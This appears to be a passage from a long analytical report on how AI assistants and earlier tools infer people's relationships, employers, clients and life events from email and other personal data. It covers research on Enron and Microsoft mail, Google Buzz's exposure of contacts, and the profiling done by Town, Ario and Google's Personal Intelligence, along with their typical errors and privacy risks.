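| Manufacturer | Manager or regular employee | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| Manufacturer | Three levels | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Enron | Manager or regular employee | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| Enron | Three levels | 0.33 | 0.64 |

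The classifiers were fairly good at telling managers from other staff, but much worse at telling the two levels of manager apart, perhaps because the manufacturer had few managers at either level. The scores are the best from many combinations of settings, so they are probably a little too high. The classifiers also had to be trained on people whose rank was already known, and an outsider with only a log wouldn't have that information.

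Managers at the manufacturer, unlike those at HP Labs, weren't always near the center of the network. Nurek and Michalski suggest that some managers don't need to communicate much, prefer other channels, or have assistants who write for them. An AI assistant that assumed the busiest correspondent was the boss could easily mistake the boss's secretary for the boss.

Both patterns appear in a much larger log. Josephs, Peng and Crawford (2022), in *Communication network dynamics in a large organizational hierarchy*, studied 241,718 Microsoft employees in May 2019. On average, 9.1% of pairs in the same team exchanged an email that month, compared with 0.2% of pairs from different teams. Senior employees tended to have more contacts. But two published methods for reconstructing the whole hierarchy from email did not consistently beat a crude baseline, which joined people through the links that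 carried the fewest emails. Josephs and colleagues also warn that much of the research relies on Enron, a failing company whose email habits may not have been typical. Email metadata seems able to reveal teams and some managers, but not a reliable chart of who reports to whom.

### One mailbox instead of a whole log

All these researchers had an entire organization's email log, while a personal assistant usually has one person's mailbox. The 485 employees at HP Labs make 117,370 possible pairs, and each employee is in only 484 of them. An employee's mailbox would show messages between two colleagues only if one of them copied the employee in or quoted the exchange later.

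Some of the methods don't work without changes when the assistant can see only one mailbox. The owner of a mailbox is always at the center of it, whatever their rank. The assistant can see that Ines often hears from the museum's director, but not how many other people the director writes to.

A private mailbox contains mail to and from relatives, doctors and accountants, often over many years. Tyler and colleagues' log had none of this because they discarded all mail to and from outsiders, partly for privacy. The assistant therefore learns less about the organization than the HP researchers did, but potentially far more about one person.

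Immersion, a tool launched by the MIT Media Lab on 30 June 2013, mapped a user's contacts from a single Gmail account. It used only the From, To, Cc and timestamp fields, according to Lumley's *Email metadata* (2013). TIME reported that everyone with whom the user had exchanged at least three emails appeared as a circle on the map. Immersion linked these contacts by looking at who appeared on the same emails. If Ines often writes to the director and the education officer together, the map can group them without access to the emails they send only to each other.

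Lumley, a statistician, mapped his university email contacts. The largest cluster had three parts: statisticians; epidemiology and genomics researchers he had worked with in person in Seattle; and researchers in the same fields whom he knew only by email. The pattern of shared messages separated the last two groups, even though email headers don't record whether people have met.

Zuckerman (2013), in *Me and my metadata*, described a map of his email metadata with a cluster for each of three organizations where he worked. His wife was the largest circle. He found this reassuring until the developers told him that partners rarely appear so large, since most couples talk face to face. Zuckerman traveled a lot, so he and his wife relied on email. Only one of his Media Lab colleagues from outside his own center appeared on the map, which he took as a sign that he was collaborating less than he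 had hoped. But a colleague's absence from the map is weak evidence of this, because people who work near each other may not need to email.

Zuckerman was particularly interested in people who connected clusters. Two old friends had links to several parts of his working life, but the software grouped one with his family because she was also close to his wife. It drew the other twice because he used two email addresses.

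Bridges could help with the question the project notifications left open for Ines. Suppose again that her sister runs the Wexley Museum. The sister writes from the museum's address on weekdays, copying in the education officer, and from a private address on Sundays, copying in several people with Ines's surname. If the assistant works out that both addresses belong to one person, it has a reason to doubt that the museum is a paying client without opening any messages.

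The dates of emails also show how a user's relationships change over time. Jagdish (2014) wrote in *Platform for visualization and temporal analysis of email data* that Immersion revealed significant events in a person's life as well as their relationships. A new job, for example, might appear as a group of new contacts who all start writing in the same month.

Zuckerman and Lumley could interpret their maps because they already knew everyone on them. Immersion couldn't identify a large circle as the user's wife. Zuckerman also had the largest network of Gmail contacts of anyone who had tried the tool. Someone who mostly communicates by phone would get a much emptier map.

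### When Google published the list

Treating frequent contacts as friends can go badly, as Google learned after it launched Buzz, a social network inside Gmail, on 9 February 2010. According to AP's *Privacy group files FTC complaint on Google Buzz* (2010), Buzz automatically created public circles of friends from the people each user emailed most.

Gmail users saw a message with two options, "Sweet! Check out Buzz" and "Nah, go to my inbox". The US Federal Trade Commission later alleged that Google didn't adequately tell people who chose the first option that their frequent contacts would be public by default. It also alleged that Google enrolled some people in certain Buzz features even though they had chosen the second option.

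Google received thousands of complaints. The FTC reported that in some cases the exposed contacts included ex-spouses, patients, students, employers and competitors. Tessler's *Google reaches privacy settlement with FTC* (2011) also lists doctors and recruiters. Nobody had to read an email to expose these contacts. Google's software had probably counted the emails correctly, but people also write often to an ex-spouse about the children, or to a recruiter about leaving their job. For a therapist, a list of frequent contacts could amount to a partial list of patients.

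Within a week, Google changed Buzz so that it only suggested contacts. Its suggestions could still be wrong, but users could now reject them before anyone else saw them. This didn't satisfy the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a watchdog group. In its *Complaint, Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief*, EPIC accused Google of trying to turn private information from Gmail into public information for Buzz.

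The FTC announced a settlement in March 2011. FTC's *Google, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2011) sets out the main requirements:

- Google must not misrepresent how it protects personal information, which explicitly includes a user's list of contacts.
- Before a change to a product leads Google to share users' information with third parties in ways that contradict its earlier statements, it must give clear notice and get their express consent.
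- Google must run a comprehensive privacy program, with an independent assessment every two years for 20 years.

Google settled without admitting that it had broken the law. One commissioner, J. Thomas Rosch, supported the settlement but had substantial reservations about the consent rule. He argued that Google had promised to ask for consent but had never promised that users would have to opt in, and he worried that the rule might be used as leverage against Google's competitors. The FTC approved the final version by four votes to none. Hunton's *Google Settles FTC Deceptive Privacy Practice Charges Regarding Google Buzz* dates the announcement to 24 October 2011.

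The consent rule applies to sharing information with third parties. It doesn't stop Google from working out who a user's closest contacts are and using that information within its own products.

### Giving the relationship a name

Google Buzz could measure how often two people wrote to each other, but it could not distinguish a friend from a divorce lawyer, which a language model can often do by reading the messages.

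In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025), Carlini, Nasr and colleagues sorted the Enron emails into 150 sets, each containing the emails one employee had sent or received. They gave each set to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with an open-ended request to describe everyone the employee was emailing. For one trader, the model identified one contact as his wife, partly because the two discussed groceries and errands, and a coworker as someone he was having an affair with. The evidence was spread across many messages, so the model had to process all his email together.

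A map like Immersion's might have shown both women as large circles, with nothing to distinguish them except perhaps the other people on their emails. Carlini and colleagues say the model was right about the affair, but they don't report how many of its other descriptions were wrong. At the time, only this model could identify the affair reliably, and running it on the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars. Models have since become much more capable.

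More systematic tests suggest caution. In *Who Are They to Each Other?*, Guan, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave models transcripts of 607 in-person conversations. With GPT-5 mini, their best method correctly judged whether two people already knew each other 71.2% of the time. When they did, it named the type of relationship correctly 46.0% of the time. Always answering "friends" would have scored higher on both tasks, because the speakers knew each other in 72.7% of the conversations, and 62% of those pairs were friends.

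The model had still learned to recognize some of the strangers. Its macro F1 score for telling strangers from acquaintances was 62.5%, compared with about 42% for a program that always chooses "acquaintances". The task was also hard for people. A mailbox should make it easier, since it contains signatures, surnames and years of messages instead of one conversation.

Language models can also give a relationship a plausible but shallow label. *SymbolicThought* (2025) describes a text in which a man with a drinking problem confides in a priest, who comforts him and persuades him to enter treatment. Human readers labeled the priest a helper and a savior, while the models labeled him someone who received information. The models also often missed in-laws, whom a reader must infer from two stated relationships.

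Names can influence the label too. *On the Influence of Gender and Race in Romantic Relationship Prediction* (2024) reports a test in which models classified the relationship between two characters from their dialogue. When one character was anonymous, the models were more likely to predict a romance if the other had a female name. An assistant could make the same mistake with a warm exchange between two colleagues, and the user might be much more offended by the label "probably your partner" than by a large circle on a map.

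Some newer systems still use counts. In one definition from *MemShift* (2026), a study of how AI systems remember facts about their users, an "important contact" is someone who attended at least five of the user's one-off meetings in the past 90 days. Recurring meetings don't count, so Ines's call with the museum every second Tuesday would not make anyone there an important contact, even if it had been going on for years.

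## How Town profiles a new user within 90 seconds

Carlini and colleagues gathered an employee's emails and asked a model to describe the people in them. Town, a San Francisco company, does something similar for every new customer before the customer asks for anything. Its assistant, which appears as a cartoon character called a Townie, reads the customer's email and calendar and writes a description of them.

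Jean-Denis Greze and Tony Vincent founded Town in late 2024. Greze, the chief executive, used to be chief technology officer of Plaid, a financial technology company. Town had almost 10,000 users by June 2026 (Lazarus, 2026, *Town’s AI assistants learn your life*). In October it raised money at a valuation of $1 billion (Dina, 2026, *Town raises $108M at $1B valuation for AI assistants that team up*). New users must connect an email account and a calendar to sign up.

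### What it told Casey Newton

Casey Newton, a technology journalist, tried Town in the summer of 2026 and interviewed Greze for Platformer's *Town's CEO on the self-organizing company*. Newton was starting a company with Kevin Roose, his co-host on the podcast *Hard Fork*, and most of the documents were somewhere in long email threads. He remembered that Town took about 90 seconds or less to give him a dossier on who he was, what he worked on and the important people in his life. Within minutes, it had also identified that he was launching a company and that his priorities included finding studio space, securing a network deal and preparing the first episode.

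Newton's emails probably stated most of this. If he had written to a landlord about a studio, Town only had to retrieve the fact that he wanted one. But Town probably had to infer that the studio, the deal and the launch mattered more than everything else in his inbox, because it's unlikely that any one message listed those priorities. Newton was impressed, but he didn't report how many mistakes the dossier contained, so his account is better evidence of Town's speed than of its accuracy.

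Newton's dossier is also weak evidence of what a mailbox alone reveals. Greze said Town writes the first dossier from a sample of recent emails and some online searches about the user. Newton has published a great deal online, and Greze guessed that this made his dossier faster to produce and more accurate than most people's. A web search could have supplied his profession, newsletter and podcast. Town more likely learned from his email that he was looking for a studio.

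Lazarus, who wrote that the biography appears in the first five minutes, is a journalist too. Town's other users include many Australian plumbers. One told the company he gets 300 emails a day about emergencies, building sites, possible clients and suppliers' bills. His first profile would be a much better test of what Town can infer from a mailbox, because a web search would probably find little about him.

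### From a quick sample to a wiki

Greze says the first version takes 30 seconds to a minute. He didn't give the sample size, but a small sample could easily miss something important. Suppose Town read 100 of Ines's recent emails, chosen at random, and 1% of her recent mail came from the Wexley Museum. The chance that the sample contained nothing from the museum would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 300 emails, it would be about 5%. A larger sample of recent mail still wouldn't help Town find a client whose project ended a year ago.

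Town then takes about a week to build a much more detailed profile in the background. Greze confirmed that the total cost can reach about $100 per user over the first two weeks, though he doesn't intend to spend that much on everyone. Most customers pay $49 to $59 a month, so $100 is roughly two months' revenue from one of them.

Town creates a private wiki of five to 20 pages that covers the user's work patterns, preferences and communication style, among other things. Town's *Profiles* also lists job title, recurring projects, frequent contacts and words the user avoids. *Walking Alongside* (Greze and Vincent, 2026) gives the example of someone who writes casually to their team and more warmly and formally to clients.

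Greze compares the wiki to a map. When the user asks for something, the assistant uses the wiki to find particular emails and events, then opens them. It also searches Gmail, the calendar and any other connected services anew for each request, so an answer can include an email that arrived after Town last updated the wiki.

Alongside the wiki, Town keeps short files on the people the user deals with. Greze described one about a contact called Alice. It records that the user has known Alice for seven years, that the relationship is mostly professional, and what the two are working on now. It also records that the user helped her get a job three years ago and opens emails to her with "Hi", while she opens hers with "What's up?"

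Some of these claims are much more likely to be right than others. An assistant can find the greetings by reading a few emails. "Seven years" may only be the time since the first email, and the two could have met long before. "Mostly professional" is the kind of judgment that GPT-5 mini often got wrong from transcripts. If Greze's example is realistic, the background work also covers much older mail than the recent sample.

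Town can connect to many other services, including Slack, Google Drive, the sales database Salesforce and the accounting program QuickBooks. A user who connects several of these would have to check the source of each claim in the wiki to know which account it came from.

### Speed before accuracy

Greze said Town wants the first dossier to arrive early, "even if it's not as accurate," because it is the first thing that changes how users feel about the product. He said people are surprised that the assistant knows them, and start to think of it as a relationship instead of a piece of software. Greze and Vincent expect the most successful AI product to be the one that feels most like a relationship. Town originally kept the wiki in the background, but showed it to users after finding that they loved reading about themselves.

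The first profile has to both help the assistant work and win over the user, and these aims can conflict. For example, telling the user "You may be starting a company, but I have read only 100 of your emails" would be more honest than presenting a confident biography, but less exciting. A user's delight is poor evidence that the profile is accurate.

Town's choice is defensible because the first version is temporary, users can edit it, and most people will notice if it gets their job wrong. They are less likely to notice what it leaves out. Ines would quickly correct a profile that called her an architect, but she might not notice that the museum's education officer was missing from her important contacts. Town uses the profile to decide which senders matter when it sorts the inbox, so the omission could push the officer's emails lower in her inbox.

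Town is much more cautious about what the assistant does than about what goes into the user's profile. By default, the assistant can draft an email but not send it, according to WorkOS's *Jean-Denis Greze on why Town's agent can't send email* (2026). Once the user has approved about ten actions of the same kind, such as forwarding bills to the accounts department, Town offers to stop asking. It never makes the offer if the user rewrote or discarded half the drafts. Greze didn't describe a similar test for claims in the profile, which can be added without approval and corrected later.

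### The right name and the wrong person

Greze calls mistakes that embarrass the user "egg on face." His example is an assistant that gets daylight saving time wrong and proposes a meeting time that's an hour off, so the user has to apologize and admit that AI wrote the email. He considers such mistakes more common than security or privacy failures, and more annoying to users.

In one of the worst recent cases, Town's briefing for a meeting described the wrong person. Town had researched the other person online and found someone with the same name and a similar job. The user concluded that they couldn't trust any of Town's briefings.

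The similar job probably made the mistake more convincing, because a matching name and a matching profession look like two pieces of evidence. Neither helps distinguish between two people who share both. The mailbox may well have contained better evidence, such as the person's email domain or a signature naming their employer. Web enrichment added a detailed biography to the user's own records and made the result worse.

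When Town's assistant finds two people with the same name and can't determine which one is coming to the meeting, it now includes both biographies and flags the uncertainty. Greze has found that users are quite forgiving when the product is open about this.

The fix works only if the assistant notices there are two candidates. Suppose Ines is about to meet a plumber who has never appeared online, and a plumber with the same name in another city has a large website. The search would return only the wrong plumber, so nothing would look ambiguous. To catch the error, the assistant would have to check the website against something in the mailbox, such as the plumber's phone number. The same problem could affect a new user's own profile, since Town also searches for the user online. It would be most likely to affect users who, unlike Newton, have common names and little public presence.

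### What Town keeps

Greze told Newton that Town tries to hold as little data as possible. It doesn't copy and index the whole mailbox, partly because that would be expensive. It deletes its session records after 15 days, but keeps them indefinitely for sessions in which the user may have asked it to remember something. It encrypts the data, and its staff can see a session only if the user ticks a box when asking for support.

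The 15-day limit applies to sessions and not to the profile, which the assistant needs for as long as the customer uses it. Under Town's *Privacy Policy*, the company generally keeps personal information while the user has an account, and afterwards for as long as it has a legitimate need, so it can keep the profile for years. Users can withdraw consent by disconnecting an account or deleting their Town account. Town then removes what they created with the service within 30 days, subject to the same exceptions.

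Greze said that the wiki is abstract and tries to leave out most private details. This probably limits the harm if someone steals it, but a summary can also be more revealing than the messages behind it. A thief would need time to work out from seven years of email that the user once helped Alice find a job, but could read it in one sentence in Alice's file.

The policy also gives Town more freedom than Greze's description might suggest, allowing it to combine users' data with information from public records, social media and data brokers. Companies often reserve rights that they don't use, so this doesn't show that brokers contribute to the dossiers. Town also asks users not to provide sensitive information, such as details of their health, which is a strange request because users must connect a whole mailbox.

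Town promises not to train AI models on data from Google accounts, but it may train its own models on other personal information unless the user switches this off. A Gmail user therefore seems to have better protection by default than an Outlook user. But Dina reported in October that, by default, Town doesn't train on anything a customer connects. The two statements may both be true if the October one refers to business customers, whose data Town's privacy policy doesn't cover. According to Town's list of suppliers (Town, 2026), it also sends data to outside AI companies, including OpenAI and Google, under contracts that forbid them to train on it.

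Google's new terms could matter more to Town than any of its own promises. If Google applied its 30-day limit to stored profiles, Town would have to rebuild each Gmail user's wiki every month. At anything close to $100 per rebuild, that would cost more than most customers pay. Town would have to make profiling much cheaper or rely more on searching the mailbox anew for each question.

### One wiki for a whole team

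A customer suggested that Town combine every employee's files on people into one company database. Greze thought this was a brilliant idea with an obvious flaw. An employee's file on Bob might mention that the two are discussing a job at Bob's company, which the employee would not want their boss to read. Telling a language model to leave out anything about personnel would help, but a single misjudgment could put everyone's salary in a shared spreadsheet.

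Greze described three ways to handle this. The most conservative is to build the team wiki only from accounts people deliberately connect for the team, not from individual mailboxes. A very small company whose members trust one another could instead agree to let the assistant read everyone's mail and accept the risk. He expects that within about five years, companies will trust specially trained models to apply a privacy policy and decide what goes into the shared wiki.

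In the WorkOS interview, Greze gave an example of what such a model might share. If a salesperson wants an introduction to a possible customer's finance chief, the assistant could report that three colleagues each have a relationship score of about 0.9 with that person, without revealing any of their emails. WorkOS calls this a signal nobody would object to sharing.

That is probably true of a customer's finance chief, but the same score for a recruiter or a divorce lawyer could be as damaging as the contact lists on Google Buzz. The model would have to rate how sensitive each relationship is as well as how close, which would require reading fairly private mail.

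Town's *Teams* describes a cautious version, in which colleagues share tools and automated routines but not their personal assistants. But when someone connects a service for the whole team, everyone gets the same access as the account that person used, so Town advises against using an administrator's account.

Dina reported that by October, Townies could also ask one another questions and hand over work, with each sharing only what its user would share and asking permission when needed. This avoids pooling everyone's files, but the assistant now has to infer what its user would be willing to share. If Ines talks freely about her clients with one colleague and never mentions them to another, her assistant has to notice the difference and guess the reason. A wrong guess could do more harm than getting her job title wrong, because she can't take back what a colleague has learned.

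Greze said that Town's contracts give an employer ownership of its employees' conversations with their Townies but forbid the employer to read them. The employer can still read the emails on its own server.

### Profiles by Claude and Ario

David Nield, a technology journalist, tested Claude on his Gmail account for TechRadar's *I connected Claude to Gmail, and it got to know me*. Nield had to ask Claude to analyze how he organized his email, whereas Town volunteers a biography. Claude worked out how he used labels and which messages he tended to leave unread, mostly newsletters, promotions and social media alerts. It could also tell press releases from emails sent by people he knew well. In its profile of him, it called his style "tersely efficient" and "low maintenance."

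Most of these claims concern the mailbox itself, so Nield could check them there without wondering what a web search had added. The description of his style is harder to test, since few busy journalists would object to it. Claude also mistakenly told him to answer a request he had already answered. His reply should have been in his sent mail, so Claude failed to retrieve it. This suggests that an assistant can describe someone's habits well and still miss an individual message. Nield found such errors rare. He also reported that Anthropic says it doesn't use personal data to build profiles of its users, though it may train models on their text unless they opt out.

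Sumit Agarwal, chief executive of the startup Ario, showed an earlier kind of profile in a talk at a conference for AI engineers (Agarwal (2024), in *The Adversarial Path to the Personal Assistant*). It was a "data portrait" of his co-founder, Mengmeng Chen, with several pages of text and a generated picture of her with a camera and a child's toys. Ario relied on sources such as Google Calendar, Amazon and the delivery service DoorDash more than on email, which it couldn't yet monitor broadly.

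Ario inferred from Chen's many daycare appointments that she was looking for childcare for her son. The appointments aren't conclusive, since a parent whose child already attends daycare also has appointments there. Ario inferred from purchases of sand toys and swim shirts that the family was planning beach trips. It also guessed that the boy went to kindergarten, though he was too young. The daycare appointments should perhaps have counted against this guess, but Ario seems to have treated the two claims separately.

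The portrait mentioned that Chen's mother was avoiding sugary food because of a medical problem with glucose. Agarwal explained that such details could come from a user's records, their Google searches or things they had told the assistant, so Ario may not have inferred this one. As in Town, the user could correct the summary, and the assistant consulted it before going back to the raw records. The written version of Agarwal's talk describes the summaries as a way to answer many questions without searching every transaction again.

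Agarwal told the audience that users owned all their data and that Ario claimed no rights in it. Ario has since moved into a different business. According to AI Engineer's *Ario*, by August 2026 the company was selling brands an analysis of purchase records that consumers had agreed to share, and was testing whether profiles built from those records could predict people's survey answers.

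## Google's Personal Intelligence and the mistakes it makes

Town and Ario had to persuade people to connect accounts that other companies run. Google already stores many people's mail, photos and searches, and on 14 January 2026 it began to let its assistant, Gemini, use them together. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) announced the feature as a beta for paying subscribers in the United States. It is off by default, and one tap connects Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search. Connecting Gmail also connects Calendar and Drive, because Google groups the three together in the settings.

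Gemini could already look things up in these apps. Fortune reported that Personal Intelligence also let it reason across a user's data and offer insights unprompted. Google published a short paper at launch explaining how the feature works and what it gets wrong.

### Choosing what the model reads

A language model can consider only a limited amount of material at once, known as its context window. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are pieces of text that average slightly less than a word. Gemini 3, the model behind the launch, has a window of one million tokens, but Venkatachary (2026) writes in *Building Personal Intelligence* that a user's emails and photos alone often exceed it "by orders of magnitude". For example, a mailbox of 40,000 messages of 500 tokens each would hold 20 million tokens, so at most a twentieth of the mail would fit, even without any photos.

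Google's solution is "context packing". The system searches the user's data for pieces that seem relevant, condenses them and puts the result in the model's context window. It relies partly on dense retrieval, which converts each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A search for restaurants the user liked could find an email that says "best dumplings of my life", which a keyword search for "restaurant" would miss.

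Packing can go wrong if the search misses an important message or the summary drops a detail that changes the meaning. In either case, Gemini could interpret everything in its context window sensibly and still give the wrong answer.

The system also has to decide whether a question calls for personal data. It answers general questions faster, and for personal ones the user may see the word "Personalizing" while Gemini searches.

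### From a hotel booking to a restaurant

In Venkatachary's main example, a user asks for "a list of restaurants for my upcoming trip" near their hotel, without naming the hotel, the city or any kind of food.

Gemini first searches recent emails about the trip, which should contain the hotel reservation and the flight's arrival time. It then looks for past restaurant reservations to work out what the user enjoys. It can also use saved places, photos, earlier chats, search queries and YouTube history. It then recommends restaurants near the hotel that seem to suit the user.

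Gemini can look up the hotel and flight in the booking emails, where the user can check them, but it has to infer the user's taste, which is less reliable. A reservation shows that someone planned to eat somewhere, but not that they chose the place or liked it. If Ines mostly books tables for lunches with the Wexley Museum's director, Gemini could end up recommending the director's favorite food. With access only to her email, Gemini could still list restaurants near the hotel, but only ones that had emailed her.

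Woodward's own example depends even less on mail. While in line at a tire shop, he asked Gemini about tires for his family's minivan. It suggested one set for daily driving and another for all weather, and mentioned road trips to Oklahoma that it had found in his photos. It also read his license plate from a photo. It used Gmail only to identify which version of the van he owned.

### The hikes Dixit's parents had already taken

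Pranav Dixit, a technology journalist, tested the feature for Business Insider soon after the launch. Landymore, in *The Amount Google's AI Knows About You*, describes the result. Dixit asked for sightseeing ideas for his parents. Gemini correctly inferred that they had already done plenty of hikes on earlier visits to the San Francisco Bay Area, so it suggested museums and gardens instead. It told Dixit which clues it had used:

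| Clue | Source | What it shows by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Emails | Mail | Unclear, since Landymore doesn't describe them |
| Parking reservation | Gmail | Someone planned to park at a certain place and time |
| Photos of a forest | Google Photos | Someone went to a forest |
| Search for "easy hikes for seniors" | Google Search | Someone wanted gentle walks, probably for older people |

The parking reservation alone would hardly have shown that Dixit's parents were hikers. The search gave a clue about who the walks were for, and the photos showed that a trip had happened. Unless other emails discussed the parents' visits, an assistant limited to mail and calendar would probably have suggested another hike.

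The four clues may also overlap. If the reservation, the photos and the search all concerned one outing, they would be good evidence of one hike but not of "plenty".

Gemini also found Dixit's license plate in his photos and his car insurance renewal date in his emails. Both are lookups, which may feel as uncanny to a user as inferences but are much easier to get right.

According to Woodward, Gemini is meant to identify the connected sources it used, and users can ask for them when it doesn't. This lets users check that the evidence it cites exists, but the list may be incomplete because a model's explanation of its answer can omit something that influenced it.

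### When the evidence concerns someone else

Venkatachary lists eight kinds of mistake and gives examples, but no figures for how often they happen. He explains the causes of only some, though most of the others follow fairly naturally from how the system works.

In one example, Gemini finds a receipt for heavy metal concert tickets and suggests similar concerts nearby. The user doesn't like heavy metal and had bought the tickets for a brother's birthday. The receipt only shows who paid, but Gemini treats the purchase as evidence of the user's own taste. Shared YouTube accounts cause the same problem because one person's viewing history includes videos chosen by the whole household.

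More evidence doesn't always help. Woodward describes a user with hundreds of photos taken at a golf course. Gemini might assume the user loves golf, when they are only there because their son plays. The photos are strong evidence that the user spends time at golf courses, but a parent watching their son play would take just as many as someone who loves golf.

This mistake could easily lead an assistant to misjudge what a user does for work, because freelancers often buy things for other people. If Ines pays for a bakery's web address and claims the money back later, the assistant could infer from the receipt in her inbox that she owns a bakery.

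Gemini can also misread family roles, such as by labeling a sibling as a friend or mistaking a mother for a grandmother because of ambiguous wording in an email. Words for relatives depend on who is speaking to whom. If Ines's mother emails Ines's son, copies Ines and signs off as "Grandma", Gemini may take her for Ines's grandmother.

Mistaking a sibling for someone else is probably the more damaging error for client lists. If Ines's sister runs the museum, an assistant that labels the sister as a friend has less reason to suspect that the work is unpaid, and one that labels her as a business contact has almost none.

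### When the evidence is out of date

Gemini often treats a record of a transaction as proof that the transaction went ahead. In Venkatachary's example, a user buys the first book in a series and returns it the next day, but Gemini recommends the sequel based on the order.

The order confirmation names the book, so a search about the user's reading will probably find it. The email about the return may contain only "Your refund is on its way". A canceled plan may not produce a second email. Suppose a café owner accepts Ines's quote by email in May and backs out by phone in June. Her mailbox would contain clear evidence that the café owner became a client, but no record of the cancellation.

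Missed life changes are harder to fix. Gemini may suggest an anniversary dinner with a partner the user has divorced, because the mailbox still contains years of evidence of the marriage. Suppose a couple exchanged 400 affectionate emails and then one about divorce lawyers. If the system picked 20 of these 401 emails at random for the model to read, it would have about a 5% chance of including the last one. A real system doesn't choose at random, and it could do much better by favoring recent mail. But a general question about the user's partner might match the affectionate emails better than the one about lawyers.

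Old clients leave the same kind of record. To recognize that Ines's work for the museum had ended, an assistant would need to notice that the emails had stopped, and a search that returns only matching messages is badly suited to that.

Gemini can also make the opposite timing mistake, such as telling a user that the deadline for a graduate program has passed when it hasn't. If it made a similar mistake about the museum's relaunch, it could treat a current client as a former one.

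When a user asks Gemini to summarize last month's activities, it may find only a fraction of them. If it found four of Ines's six clients, anyone other than Ines might think the list was complete.

### True facts in the wrong answer

Gemini can make an answer worse by relying too heavily on a correct inference about the user, a problem Google calls "tunnel vision". If a user's inbox contains an email about their job as a software engineer, Gemini may start to base its responses on that job. A user who likes coffee shops may ask for a trip to Australia and get an itinerary full of them, and someone with a marathon coming up may ask about socks and be told only about running socks.

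The system retrieves a fact because it might be relevant, and the model then has to judge how much that fact matters. Models seem inclined to use the facts they are given. In Tom's Guide's *I turned off Gemini Personal Intelligence for a week*, a journalist found that with the feature off, Gemini focused more on the current request and stopped working in details from unrelated chats. This is one person's impression, and it concerns old conversations more than email, but it fits Google's account.

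The job email would mislead Gemini about the user's job only if the email was old or about a position they had turned down. But even a correct inference about the job could lead to a wrong one later. For example, an assistant that has inferred that Ines designs websites may take her dentist's announcement of a new website as a sign that the dentist is her client.

### Corrections that don't last

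Users can correct Gemini by telling it, for example, "Remember, I prefer window seats", but it sometimes overlooks these corrections. In Venkatachary's example, a user says they don't usually eat steak, and a week later Gemini recommends a steakhouse again.

He adds that this happens more often with ambiguous prompts. A likely reason is that the system has to find the correction, just as it has to find any other information. A request for "somewhere nice on Friday" doesn't mention steak, so the search may miss the correction and turn up an old steakhouse booking. Ines might explain that the food bank whose website she maintains doesn't pay her, then ask a month later for a letter telling her clients about higher rates. If the system misses the correction, the food bank could get the letter.

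Gemini now offers some users a memory summary, which they can open by asking, "What do you know about me?" The summary makes some mistakes easier to find, and according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, users can add details to it, fix errors or delete entries.

Removing a fact takes more work. Google tells users to delete every chat that contains it and disconnect the app it came from. If they do only one of these, Gemini may find the fact again in an old chat or in the app. To remove one wrong claim about a client that came from Gmail, a user therefore has to disconnect Gmail altogether, even if the connection is otherwise useful.

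Deleting the original email may not change Gemini's answers for days. This suggests that Gemini relies partly on an index or stored summaries instead of rereading the whole mailbox for each question. Venkatachary expects products like Gemini to use personal information as "a continuous stream of context" for every interaction.

### The rule about sensitive subjects

Woodward says Gemini "aims to avoid making proactive assumptions about sensitive data like your health". It will discuss such data if the user asks.

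The rule doesn't stop Gemini from reading messages about health or from making inferences about health when the user asks for them. It is also an aim, and Google hasn't published a figure for how often Gemini meets it.

An assistant can also act on an assumption without stating it. If a user has booked only kosher restaurants for years, a good list for their next trip would include some, and Gemini could produce it without mentioning religion. It isn't clear whether this would break the rule, and most users would probably be annoyed if Gemini ignored the pattern. Dixit's result raises a similar question. Gemini said it suggested museums because his parents had already hiked a lot, but a search for "easy hikes for seniors" could also support an assumption about how far they can walk.

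Client relationships probably fall outside the rule in most cases. Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps* warns that connected data may touch on subjects the user finds sensitive, "like race, religion, and health, or confidential info". This warning is about the data and doesn't define the rule, but it suggests what Google has in mind. Of these categories, a designer's clients could fit only "confidential info". The same page promises "insights about you, your relationships, and people in your world", so identifying the people Ines works for is close to what Google built the feature to do. Google also treats the email about the software engineer's job as a problem of relevance, and nothing in that example suggests Gemini should have avoided inferring the job.

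The case is stronger for a therapist, whose client list reveals something about other people's health. But Google's example is "your health", meaning the user's, not the patients'. A divorce lawyer's client list would be even less likely to qualify, since it concerns neither health nor religion. In both professions, the fact that someone is a client can itself be confidential.

Google protects confidential material mainly by advising users not to connect apps containing confidential information that they wouldn't want human reviewers to see or Google to use for training. A therapist who followed this advice would have to leave Gmail disconnected, since a patient's emails are hard to separate from the rest of the mailbox. Ines might have to do the same if she had signed a confidentiality agreement with one client. If she asked Gemini outright who her clients were, the rule about proactive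 assumptions wouldn't apply.

### From suggestions to tasks

AP's *Google offers users option to plug AI mode into their photos* reported that Personal Intelligence reached AI Mode, the chatbot inside Google Search, on 22 January. That version started with Gmail and Photos, with Calendar to follow. In March, Google's *Bringing the power of Personal Intelligence to more people* announced that Americans without a subscription could use the feature too.

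Google then extended the feature to paying subscribers in most other countries. Google (2026) announced the Malaysian launch in April, and Thurrott's *Google Delivers Personal Intelligence in Gemini (Mostly) Worldwide* notes that the wider release left out the European Economic Area (EEA), Switzerland and the United Kingdom. By late November, Google's *Personal Intelligence* described a beta for eligible adults everywhere except those places and Nigeria. The feature still works only with personal accounts, so an employee can't connect a company mailbox that runs on Google Workspace, though a freelancer can connect an ordinary Gmail account she uses for business.

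Google has also found more uses for the data. In June it let Americans use their photos and other connected apps to generate personalized images for free, according to *Gemini's smartest image feature is no longer locked behind a paywall* (Bonggolto, 2026). In October it clarified that the data could help personalize ads, according to *Google makes a privacy policy exception to use your Gmail and Photos* (Sood, 2026).

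Gemini can now act on what it infers, which is the most important change for anyone worried about mistakes. Google introduced an agent, Gemini Spark, that carries out longer jobs for the user. Sharma (2026) reported in *More people can now try Gemini Spark as Google broadens access* that it reached more subscribers on 24 July. Google has since renamed it Tasks, and by 3 December it was free in 190 countries, though not in the UK or the EU, according to Kowalski (2026) in *Gemini Tasks Is Now Free in 190 Countries*.

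When Gemini carries out tasks, it can draw on Personal Intelligence and connected apps, and it passes on information that other services need to finish a job. Google warns that this may include details the user finds sensitive, and that Gemini can make purchases or share data unexpectedly. In January, if Gemini missed that a user had divorced, it could awkwardly suggest an anniversary dinner. An agent making the same mistake could book the table and give the restaurant the former partner's name.

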